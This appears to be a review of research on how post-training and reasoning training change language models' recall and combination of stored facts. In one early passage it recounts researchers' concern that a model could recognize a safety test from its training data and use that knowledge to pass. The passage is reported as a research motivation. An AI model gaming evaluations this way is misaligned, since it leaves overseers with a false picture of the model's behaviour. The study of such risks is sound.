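# How instruction tuning and reasoning training affect a language model's use of knowledge stored in its weights

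## Stored knowledge, out-of-context reasoning and the stages of post-training

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Training on trillions of words also teaches it facts, such as birth years and prize winners. These facts are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the model can use them later without looking anything up. Developers then train the model further, in what they call post-training, so that it follows instructions and, in many recent models, reasons at length in writing before it answers. Researchers disagree about how post-training affects the model's use of the facts it has already learned.

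*Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking a model which writer won the Nobel Prize in the year Taylor Swift was born. If the user tells the model to answer immediately, it gives only the name, Camilo José Cela. If it is free to write more, it may first state that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the literature prize that year, and then give his name as the answer.

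Both answers draw on the weights, since the question supplies neither the year nor the winner, but the model combines the two facts in different places. A model's context is all the text available to it, including the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far. Once "1989" is in the context, the model only has to answer a one-step question about the prize of 1989. The direct answer never states the year. If the name is right, and the model did not simply memorize it, then the network combined the two facts internally during the forward pass (the computation that produces the next word).

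Out-of-context reasoning means reaching a conclusion from facts learned in training when neither the facts nor the intermediate steps appear in the context. By this definition, only the direct answer to the Nobel question counts, because in the written answer the model recalls the facts and then reasons over them as ordinary text. That ability is also useful, but a model that has it may still fail when it must answer immediately, and a training method that improves the written answer does not necessarily improve the direct one.

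Definitions of out-of-context reasoning vary. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave the first in *Taken out of context*. They worried that a model might recognize a safety test from papers in its training data and use what it knew to pass. They define a model as reasoning out of context when a training document influences its output even though the document's relation to the prompt is far from obvious. They concede that nearly everything a language model does meets this standard to some degree. They also excluded chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, partly because human overseers could read those steps and catch the problem. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) define it more loosely, as a model drawing on documents from its fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of text) to answer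 prompts unlike those documents.

Evans also counts induction as out-of-context reasoning. For example, a model trained on the distances between an unnamed "City 12345" and many known cities might then name the city. "Reasoning" may not be the right word for such cases. Wang and colleagues found that in several of them, fine-tuning had essentially added one constant vector to the network's internal activity, which steered the model toward a general concept. The dispute over post-training is mostly about a narrower set of cases, in which the training text stated the facts outright and the model must reverse them, combine them or act on them.

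### Three tests

A reversal test asks for a fact in the opposite direction from the one in which the model learned it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Ignorance of logic does not explain this, because a model answers the reversed question correctly when the original fact is in its prompt. It fails only when the fact has to come from the weights. Outsiders do not know how often each order occurred in the training text for real celebrities, so the researchers also fine-tuned models on invented people, such as a Daphne Barrington who directed "A Journey Through Time", and gave each test fact in one order only.

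The Nobel question is a two-hop question, meaning that it needs two stored facts and does not name the bridge entity that joins them, which here is the year 1989. A wrong answer is informative only if the model can recall each fact when asked for it alone, since otherwise the model may just lack one of them. A right answer may not show that the model combined the facts, because the training text may already state the combined fact. Evans grants that one often cannot be sure, and recommends pairing facts that hardly anyone would have had a reason to write about together, such as a pop singer's birth and a Spanish novelist's prize.

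The last of the three tests concerns behaviour. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin, which answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. They then prompted the model as Pangolin with an ordinary question in English that didn't mention German. A model passes if it replies in German. Declarative generalization is this ability to behave in line with a description read in training without having seen the behaviour demonstrated. A harder version leaves out the name Pangolin and refers only to the company that makes it, Latent AI, so the model has to connect two documents and act on the result. Describing what Pangolin does turned out to be easier than doing it, so a test that only asks for the description would not show whether a model can act on it.

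The models that learned the chatbot descriptions and the GPT-3 models in the experiment on invented people were all base models, meaning they had only been pretrained. These early studies established the tests, but they were not designed to compare the same model before and after post-training.

### From base model to reasoning model

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The model acquires most of its factual knowledge during this stage. The steps are unusually easy to follow for the Olmo 3 models, because the Allen Institute for AI has released their data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, programming and question answering, and finally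 on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to improve its handling of long documents.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions of the same sort. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to a range of base models. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the researchers wrapped each question in a template, a fixed text that sets the scene as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template, which led the researchers to suspect that Qwen's developers had included question-and-answer text in pretraining. Olmo 3's developers deliberately put instructions and written reasoning into the second part of base training. Base models from different families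 therefore differ in how much they have already been trained on text of this kind.

The term "base" can be misleading. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) uses "Base" to label the row of results for its experiment's starting point, but the models in that row have already gone through instruction tuning.

Supervised instruction tuning comes next. Developers collect requests paired with good replies and train the model to predict each reply token by token. The learning rule is the same as in pretraining, and only the training data is different.

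In preference training, the model learns from pairs of replies to the same request, one better and one worse. Some developers use the pairs to train a separate reward model that scores replies, then train the language model to produce replies that score well. Others use direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model to make the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the better replies from a large Qwen3 model and the worse ones from a very small one. Training a development model to prefer the better replies raised its average score from 70.3 to 72.9, whereas continuing supervised training on the better replies alone lowered it to 64.5. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has gone through supervised tuning and often preference training as well.

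A reasoning model has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers make these models in two main ways, and often use both.

One is distillation, in which an existing reasoning model writes out solutions and another model, the student, learns to imitate them by ordinary supervised training. The Chinese company DeepSeek made a widely used set of small models this way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, lists students of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters built on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and says the Qwen students were trained on about 800,000 samples curated with the larger DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek did not run reinforcement learning on the students. They write like a reasoning model because they were trained to imitate one, and papers that list them among reasoning models can blur the important difference between imitation and reinforcement learning.

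The other way is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, an automatic checker compares the final answer with the known solution or runs the program against test cases, and training makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek reported the best-known case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model, skipped supervised tuning, and rewarded it for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between the required tags, without constraining the content of the reasoning. The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, during training, and its responses grew steadily longer.

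R1-Zero is unusual because its post-training consisted only of reinforcement learning. Its outputs mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, in more stages. It began with thousands of conversational examples and a round of reinforcement learning. Supervised training on filtered outputs and other material followed, and then a second round of reinforcement learning, whose last 400 steps also used reward models for human preferences. Any comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and an instruction-tuned model is therefore a comparison of two whole training recipes. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, acknowledge this limitation in their own comparisons of released models, which they describe as observational. They ran separate controlled experiments to isolate the effect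 of reinforcement learning.

Little of this training is meant to improve factual recall. Ettinger and colleagues used 104,869 prompts in reinforcement learning for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. About half are mathematics and programming problems, and much of the rest tests whether the model follows formatting instructions. Any improvement in recalling facts, such as who won a Nobel Prize in 1989, is therefore largely a side effect.

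### The group-relative update

The rule that turns rewards into changes of the weights matters for what follows, because it determines which answers training can strengthen. The usual choice is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of G answers to one question. Each answer i receives a reward r_i, here 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. In the simpler of two common versions, the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward:

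A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

The training step then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The full objective also limits how far one step can move the model.

Suppose the model samples eight answers and one is correct. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and each of the seven wrong ones gets 0 − 0.125 = −0.125. The advantages sum to zero, and the update pushes the model strongly toward the correct answer and weakly away from each wrong one. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

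The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example that is about 0.33, so the advantages become roughly 2.65 and −0.38. Liu and colleagues dropped the division, objecting that it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, and Olmo 3 also omits it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when rewards are simply right or wrong, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to its square without it. A question with one success in eight, such as one about a fact the model produces only occasionally, therefore moves the model about 66% as much as an evenly split question with the division, and about 44% as much without it.

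Reinforcement learning of this kind is on-policy: the model trains on answers sampled from its own current version. Supervised tuning and distillation use a fixed set of texts written by people or other models, and direct preference optimization usually uses fixed pairs of answers. On-policy training can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces one. When each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a group of eight contains no correct answer about 66% of the time (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66), and the question contributes nothing to training on that pass. If the chance is zero, the question contributes nothing on any pass unless training on other questions raises that chance.

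### Counting more than one attempt

A measure called pass@k captures the same idea for testing. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability p and the samples are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that produces a fact one time in twenty (p = 0.05) can seem to lack it when judged on one answer. With 32 attempts (k = 32), the chance that all fail is 0.95^32, or about 0.19, so the chance of producing the fact at least once (pass@32) is about 0.81.

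This makes pass@k useful for distinguishing a missing fact from one that is hard to elicit. If post-training raises p from 0.05 to 0.5, pass@1 rises tenfold, while pass@32 rises only from 0.81 to almost 1. A large gain at k = 1 that shrinks as k grows suggests that training has moved probability onto answers the model could already give. Yang and colleagues follow their models from k = 1 to k = 256 for this reason, and Liu and colleagues use pass@8 to judge whether a base model succeeds often enough to give reinforcement learning correct answers to reinforce.

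The formula holds for one question, and an average over many questions hides how p varies among them. If half the questions in a set have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0, the average is again 0.05, but pass@32 over the set is only about 0.48. A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Blind guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options reaches a pass@16 of about 0.99, regardless of what the model has stored.

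### The question in dispute

Post-training may change what a model can do with stored facts in a direct answer, or only what it can do after writing out intermediate steps. If a reasoning model does better than the instruction-tuned version on the Nobel question, the entire difference may come from writing "1989" first. Testing this would require asking the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of one model the same question without letting them write anything before the answer.

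There are three current views of how post-training affects a model's use of stored knowledge. Zhang and colleagues hold that reasoning training teaches a model to search its own memory, typically by writing out related facts until it reaches the one it needs. Yang and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning can make stored facts easier to recall directly, without written reasoning. The third view is that pretraining sets the limit and post-training mostly raises the probability of outputs the base model could already produce. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) supports this view with a proof that, in the worst case, any post-training method that learns from the correctness of final answers may need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the base model.

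These views can overlap, but they differ most clearly in what they predict for direct answers. If the benefit comes from written search, much of it should disappear when the model answers without writing out its reasoning. If reinforcement learning has made the facts themselves more accessible, the benefit should remain. Even then, better recall of single facts would not amount to better out-of-context reasoning. A model can become quicker at recalling the 1989 laureate and Swift's birth year, and still be unable to combine the two facts without writing anything down.

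## What instruction tuning changes, and how to compare it fairly with a base model

To tell the three views apart, a study has to vary the model version (base, instruction-tuned or reasoning) separately from the answer mode (answering directly, or thinking, which means writing intermediate text first). Testing each version in each mode gives six scores. Comparing only a reasoning model that thinks with an instruction-tuned model that answers directly changes both the version and the mode at once.

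### Version and answer mode

Let D stand for a version's accuracy in direct answering and T for its accuracy with thinking. The gap between the reasoning model's thinking score and the instruction-tuned model's direct score then splits into two parts:

T(reasoning) − D(instruction-tuned) = [D(reasoning) − D(instruction-tuned)] + [T(reasoning) − D(reasoning)]

The first bracket is the change in direct answering, and the second is the additional gain from thinking. Only the first can reflect better out-of-context reasoning. The table below gives invented percentages of two-hop questions answered correctly.

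| Version (invented numbers) | Direct | Thinking | Gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| Reasoning model A | 26 | 58 | 32 |
| Reasoning model B | 50 | 58 | 8 |

Models A and B both reach 58% with thinking, which is 34 points above the instruction-tuned model's direct answers. In A, 2 of those points come from better direct answering and 32 from thinking, while in B, 26 come from better direct answering and 8 from thinking. The thinking scores alone don't show this difference. Reasoning training also accounts for only part of A's 32 points, because the instruction-tuned model already gains 16 points when it writes out its steps.

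The direct column also needs a check on recall, because a model's score can rise without any improvement in combining facts. Suppose the instruction-tuned model can recall both facts for 60% of the questions and combines them correctly in 40% of those cases, so it scores 24% (0.6 × 0.4). If further training raises the 60% to 65% and the 40% stays the same, the score becomes 26%, which would account for all of model A's direct gain. Scoring only the questions whose two facts the model can recall separately removes this effect.

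### What can fake a difference

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas argue in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) that a base model's wrong answers are ambiguous evidence, because a likely continuation of the text can be an error. A textbook may print a question, a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may complete "Answer:" with the mistake. Better data would not remove the problem, because good textbooks contain such passages. Chan and colleagues found some in an Olmo pretraining corpus, including one on a common error in applying supply and demand. The argument seems weaker for single facts, where the most likely completion of a sentence such as "Taylor Swift was born in" is usually true.

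Researchers usually deal with this through few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, gave base models such examples solely to teach them the answer format. They also set stopping points to cut off any further questions the base models wrote.

Examples in the prompt can greatly change a comparison. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) measured pass@20 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Without examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8%, and the instruction-tuned version scored 32.7 points lower. With eight worked examples, the base version solved 95.4% and the instruction-tuned version 91.5%. The gap shrank to about 4 points, and in this test mainly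 the instruction-tuned version needed the examples.

This does not show that base models reason better, because Munjal and colleagues decoded the two versions differently. They started each base model's answers from several different first tokens, which produces varied attempts, but used ordinary random sampling for the instruction-tuned models. At least one of their tables also looks wrong. On a test of clinical calculations, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores, to two decimal places, in six of seven categories, which is very unlikely for two unrelated models.

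The choice of grader can also create a gap between the two versions' scores. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, Munjal and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the instruction-tuned one under a standard grader that relies on formatting rules. Under Math-Verify, which checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, the base version led by 0.8 points. For the much larger Kimi-K2, changing the grader changed which version was ahead.

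Answer format also affects scores on factual questions. Strict exact-match scoring accepts "Christopher Nolan" but rejects "The director was Christopher Nolan", so a model can gain points by learning to answer briefly. Training can also make a model worse at following the expected format. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, noticed that their models had difficulty keeping to a question-and-answer format after several passes over raw documents. They mixed 64 question-answer pairs into the training to prevent this, and reported two less strict scores alongside exact match.

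Released versions of a model differ in both training data and method, as with DeepSeek-R1, and Munjal and colleagues say they cannot tell from their comparison which part of instruction tuning matters. A cleaner experiment starts several training runs from the same weights and changes only one thing between them.

A model can also reason in a mode intended for direct answers. Hybrid models such as Qwen3 offer a thinking mode and a no-think mode in one set of weights, and the user switches between them with a marker in the prompt. In no-think mode, Qwen3's prompt template supplies an empty thinking block, so the model starts on its visible answer, but it can still reason within that answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 63% on the 2024 AIME in thinking mode, with responses averaging 11,394 tokens, and 24% in no-think mode, with responses averaging 4,062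 tokens. That average is far too long for the no-think responses to count as direct answers. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the no-think setting of released hybrid models as a softened form of thinking.

Reinforcement learning increases the leakage of thinking into no-think mode. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in no-think mode on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, while its average response grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and reflective words and phrases such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response.

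Zhu and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the thinking mode the model already had. At each layer of the original network, they identified eight directions along which its internal activity differs between thinking and no-think modes. They then ran the trained model and reset its activity along those directions to what the original model produces on the same text. This removed 75% of the gain. In another experiment, they tripled the weight changes from training. About half of the responses then contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although the prompt had already closed the block. The original model never wrote that marker in 1,260 no-think responses. Scaling up the weight changes raised accuracy to at most 72%, just under the original model's 74% in thinking mode.

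Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, obtained a similar result on three hybrid models and three training methods, using a single direction. Pushing an untrained model's activity toward its own thinking mode reproduced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's gain. By reversing the shift in nine trained versions that had improved, they estimated that 42% to 79% of the gain depended on it. Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect, so the losses from reversing the shift do not simply reflect damage from the intervention.

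Both studies used competition mathematics, so they do not show how much leakage affects factual questions. A cap on answer length is a simple safeguard. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of factual recall, allowed at most 16 tokens, which is enough for a place name but leaves little room for reasoning. A "no-think" label is weak evidence that a model answered directly unless the study also limits response lengths or at least reports them.

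### How much of the gap is a matter of prompting

A base model can improve a great deal without any change to its weights. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of the response and let the model write the rest. They chose these tokens without using correct answers. For each model and prompt, they listed 20 openings the model was already fairly likely to produce, sampled 16 responses per opening to each of 30 mathematics problems, and kept the opening whose responses agreed most on the final answers.

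For Olmo-3-7B, the method selected a cue made up of a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Wang and colleagues tested the base model with and without this cue, and compared it with a version that the Allen Institute had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone. The scores are percentages of correct single answers.

| Benchmark | Base, no cue | Base, with cue | After reinforcement learning |
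|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |

With the cue, base models score as well as or better than models trained by reinforcement learning on the first three sets, but worse on the two harder competitions. Opening with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.2% to 86.6%, about the same as the version trained by reinforcement learning.

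Longer responses alone don't explain the gain. The cue lengthened Olmo's average response on MATH-500 from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but opening with "To" produced responses roughly twice as long as the cue did and did worse than no cue. When Wang and colleagues cut all responses to the same length, the cue still helped at lengths of 1,000 tokens or more.

Reinforcement learning had itself made these openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and that of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. When the models from before and after training continued the same text, their predictions differed most at the first two positions and only slightly after that. On these problems, training seems to have mostly changed the probability of the opening, and not the probability of the continuation given that opening.

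The cue's effect came from the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the later part of Olmo's base training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated this stage of training on 10 billion tokens. When responses started with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

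Base models without such examples may have no effective cue, and the researchers found none for Llama-3.1-8B. The cue also does not replace full post-training. On MATH-500, the Olmo-3-7B base model scored 77.9% with its cue, while the released reasoning version scored 96.5%.

These results also suggest that worked examples may not be enough to make a comparison fair. With four examples in the prompt and no cue, Olmo-3-7B scored 38.8% on MATH-500. Adding a similar cue after the examples raised this to 67.5%. A bad prompt can also lower a trained model's score. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 60.5% on GSM8K with the prompt from its training, but 6.3% with a different prompt that asked for the answer in a box. A researcher who used only the second prompt might have concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model much worse.

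Changing how text is sampled from a model can have an effect of similar size. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses power sampling, which favours responses that have a high overall probability under the base model. It raises the probability of each whole response to a power α and then rescales. Lowering the temperature, a more familiar method, does the same to each token in turn.

Power sampling and lowering the temperature can favour different responses. Suppose a model gives one response beginning with A a probability of 0.4, and three responses beginning with B a probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, power sampling squares the probability of each full response, so A gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B gets 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, which makes A the more likely start. Lowering the temperature by the same amount squares the total probability of each first token, so A gets 0.4² = 0.16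 and B gets 0.6² = 0.36, which makes B more likely. Power sampling therefore favours an opening that leads to one high-probability response over an opening that leads to several low-probability ones.

Nobody can compute these weights over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their method drafts some text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely the model rates each version. With α = 4, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8% on MATH500, close to the 78.5% the model reached after GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0%, about two-thirds of the GRPO gain. On the HumanEval programming tasks, power sampling scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the GRPO model, which was trained only on mathematics. To get its extra accuracy, the base model generates nearly nine times as many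 tokens as it does with ordinary sampling.

Their largest advantage over GRPO, about 60 points on HumanEval, deserves less weight. It comes from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which they list as a base model although it is instruction-tuned. GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so much of the gap reflects GRPO training that transferred badly to programming.

Both techniques improve a base model's long written answers to mathematics and programming problems. The results show that a base model's score when it reasons before answering depends heavily on how researchers elicit that reasoning. A poor setup can therefore make post-training appear to create an ability the base model already had. Neither study tested whether a base model can combine two stored facts in a direct answer.

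### What instruction tuning does to stored facts

Instruction tuning appears to leave most facts where pretraining put them. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base, supervised-tuned and fully instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave each model pairs of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. While the model processed the false statement, they replaced its internal activity at one layer and one word with the activity from the true statement. If the model's answer moved toward "true", that location carried information about the fact. They repeated this for every layer and word to map these locations in each version.

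For the Llama models, the maps of the base and tuned versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. When Du and colleagues also copied activity between versions, activity from the base model almost always worked in the tuned one, but the reverse often failed. They infer that tuning keeps the base model's way of representing facts and adds new representations that the base model cannot use.

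The maps are coarse because the researchers set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing them. The task is also easier than recall, since each statement already names both the city and the country. Two models could store a fact in the same place and still differ in how reliably they produce it when asked.

Some tuning methods change a model's answers more than others. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) compared LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, with tuning all the weights. LoRA mostly changed how responses began, and the rest came largely from pretrained knowledge. Full tuning changed word choices much more and tended to make the knowledge in the answers worse. A model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples outperformed one fully tuned on a dataset 326 times larger.

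Researchers call the abilities a model loses in this training the alignment tax. Average scores can hide it, because a newly correct answer cancels a newly wrong one. Harmon and colleagues therefore followed individual questions through almost 30 combinations of model and training. They counted how many went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. For multiple-choice questions with k options, they estimate the share that goes from right to wrong by chance as

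(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options and 60% accuracy both times, this is 0.4/3 × 0.4, so about 5% of questions would seem forgotten even though the model's knowledge had not changed.

After this correction, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The losses were greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and the clearest gains were in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. All the models were prompted to reason step by step, so these results belong in the thinking column. Harmon and colleagues also caution that when a model starts getting a question wrong, it may still store the fact but no longer recall it with that prompt.

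Ye and colleagues tested direct recall. They sorted facts about places by how often a pretrained Llama model completed them correctly, then fine-tuned copies of the model on questions about facts from one group at a time. Across five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, accuracy peaked after 240 training questions, and models trained on 1,920 did up to 14% worse.

Training on facts the model did not know was the most harmful. After training on 1,920 such questions, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 83.5% of questions about the facts it had originally known best, compared with 93.2% for a copy trained on familiar facts. The damage extended to topics outside the training questions. Ye and colleagues then returned the most-changed weights to their pretrained values. They could undo up to 90% of the changes without hurting performance, and in some cases performance improved by more than 10%. Many of the changes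 were therefore unnecessary for answering the questions, and some were harmful. The tuning data consisted entirely of short factual questions, so the size of the loss may be different in a general instruction-tuned model.

The order of training also matters. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from new documents if it has already practised answering questions. They used Wikipedia articles about 2023, which Llama-2 had mostly not seen, and asked the model questions about films. Before training, Llama-2 7B answered 9.5% of the questions correctly. Training on the articles raised this to 27.6%, and then instruction tuning on questions about other films raised it only to 30.3%.

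Jiang and colleagues then reversed the order. They trained the model first on questions and answers about other films, then on those questions together with the matching articles, and finally on the articles for the test. It answered 48.1% of the test questions correctly. A simpler version of the method raised Llama-2 70B's score from 46.4% to 62.7%. They propose that a model that has learned how people ask for facts stores new ones in a form that suits such questions.

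The controls support the importance of order. With the repetitions grouped together during practice, the 7B model scored 38.2% when each question came before its article and 27.2% when it came after. Mixing the test articles back into instruction tuning left the score for the usual order at 30.2%, so forgetting did not explain its weak result. The benefit also carried over to new subjects. Practice on topics other than film gave 36.9%, compared with 23.6% for the usual order with the same topics.

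The idea built on Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's earlier finding that small models could answer questions about new people after training on a mixture of biographies and questions. Newer base models such as Olmo 3 already train on some question-answer data during pretraining. Ye and colleagues later found that question-answer training can also weaken recall of facts the model already had. Each of Jiang and colleagues' questions asks for a single fact stated in an article, so the gains they report are in recall. Even with those gains, accuracy from memory remained well below the 72.2% that Llama-2 7B reached before any of this training when it had the article in its context.

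## The view that reasoning training teaches models to search their memory in writing

Zhang and colleagues hold that an instruction-tuned model often gets a factual question wrong even though its weights contain the answer. In their view, the model learns the facts in pretraining, and reasoning training only teaches it to search for them in writing. *SSRL* (2025) applies this idea by using reinforcement learning to train a model to act as its own search engine, retrieving information from its weights instead of the web.

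### Facts a model stores but does not produce

The view holds only if models store many facts that they fail to produce. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) looked for such facts by giving 16 instruction-tuned models the first token of the correct answer and letting them complete it. On English questions with answers longer than one token, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of a model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

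The hint also gives away information, since anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore checked whether the models could correct the same errors without a hint, by writing out their reasoning in up to 16 attempts. Llama-3.1 8B got the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. In another test, the researchers gave models either the correct first token or a wrong one that suited the same type of question and had been rated about equally likely by the model. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This preference is modest, but it is hard to explain if the models had stored nothing about the answer.

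*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models can produce 10% to 20% of facts only when they think. For Gemini-3-Pro, thinking added 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. Models therefore probably store many facts they do not readily produce, and writing probably helps them reach some of these. Researchers have to compare models with different training to find out whether reasoning training teaches models to use writing this way.

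### Medical codes

Zhang and colleagues compared eight pairs of instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Their clearest results come from MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test on the meaning of medical codes. The codes form a hierarchy of broad categories divided into narrower ones, so a model can approach an unfamiliar code through the categories above it. The researchers used a direct prompt, which requested only the final answer, and a structured prompt with instructions to recall the code's category and structure, consider each option and then choose.

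One question asks what code 57.95 means in a standard list of hospital procedures. The options are relief of pressure in the eye, replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter, fusion of a joint, and biopsy of the heart. Under the direct prompt, DeepSeek-V3 chose the eye procedure. Under the structured prompt, it wrote that category 57 covers operations on the bladder and that .95 stands for replacing a urinary catheter. It then ruled out the other options because their codes fall in other ranges. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model of the pair, worked through the code in a similar way without the structured prompt. It recalled that codes 55 to 59 cover the urinary system, 57.9 covers other operations on the bladder, and 57.95 is catheter replacement.

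The table gives the percentage of medical-code questions each model answered correctly, taking its most frequent answer over three runs.

| Pair | Instruction-tuned, direct | Reasoning, direct | Gap | Instruction-tuned, structured | Reasoning, structured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9 | 48.2 | 10.3 | 46.9 | 50.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.8 | 40.0 | 6.2 | 40.6 | 42.1 | 1.5 |
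| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 39.8 | 49.8 | 10.0 | 48.9 | 47.6 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 54.2 | 64.1 | 9.9 | 63.1 | 58.0 | −5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.1 | 77.8 | 23.7 | 71.7 | 79.2 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6 | 79.4 | 26.8 | 78.5 | 77.4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 59.5 | 83.4 | 23.9 | 75.0 | 83.0 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 69.9 | 90.5 | 20.6 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 3.6 |

The structured prompt cut the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 from 23.7 to 7.5 points. V3 gained 17.6 points, while R1 gained only 1.4. One would expect this if V3 had the knowledge and R1 already tended to search for it without the prompt. The pattern is less clear for Qwen3-235B-A22B, where the prompt also lowered the reasoning model's score by 6.1 points.

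Reasoning models still think under the "direct" prompt, so these scores do not show that they are better at direct answering. Zhang and colleagues note that these models print only a short final answer, and therefore publish the internal reasoning that came before it, such as R1's route to code 57.95. In the notation introduced earlier, the 23.7-point gap is T(reasoning) − D(instruction-tuned), so both the model and the answer mode differ between the two scores.

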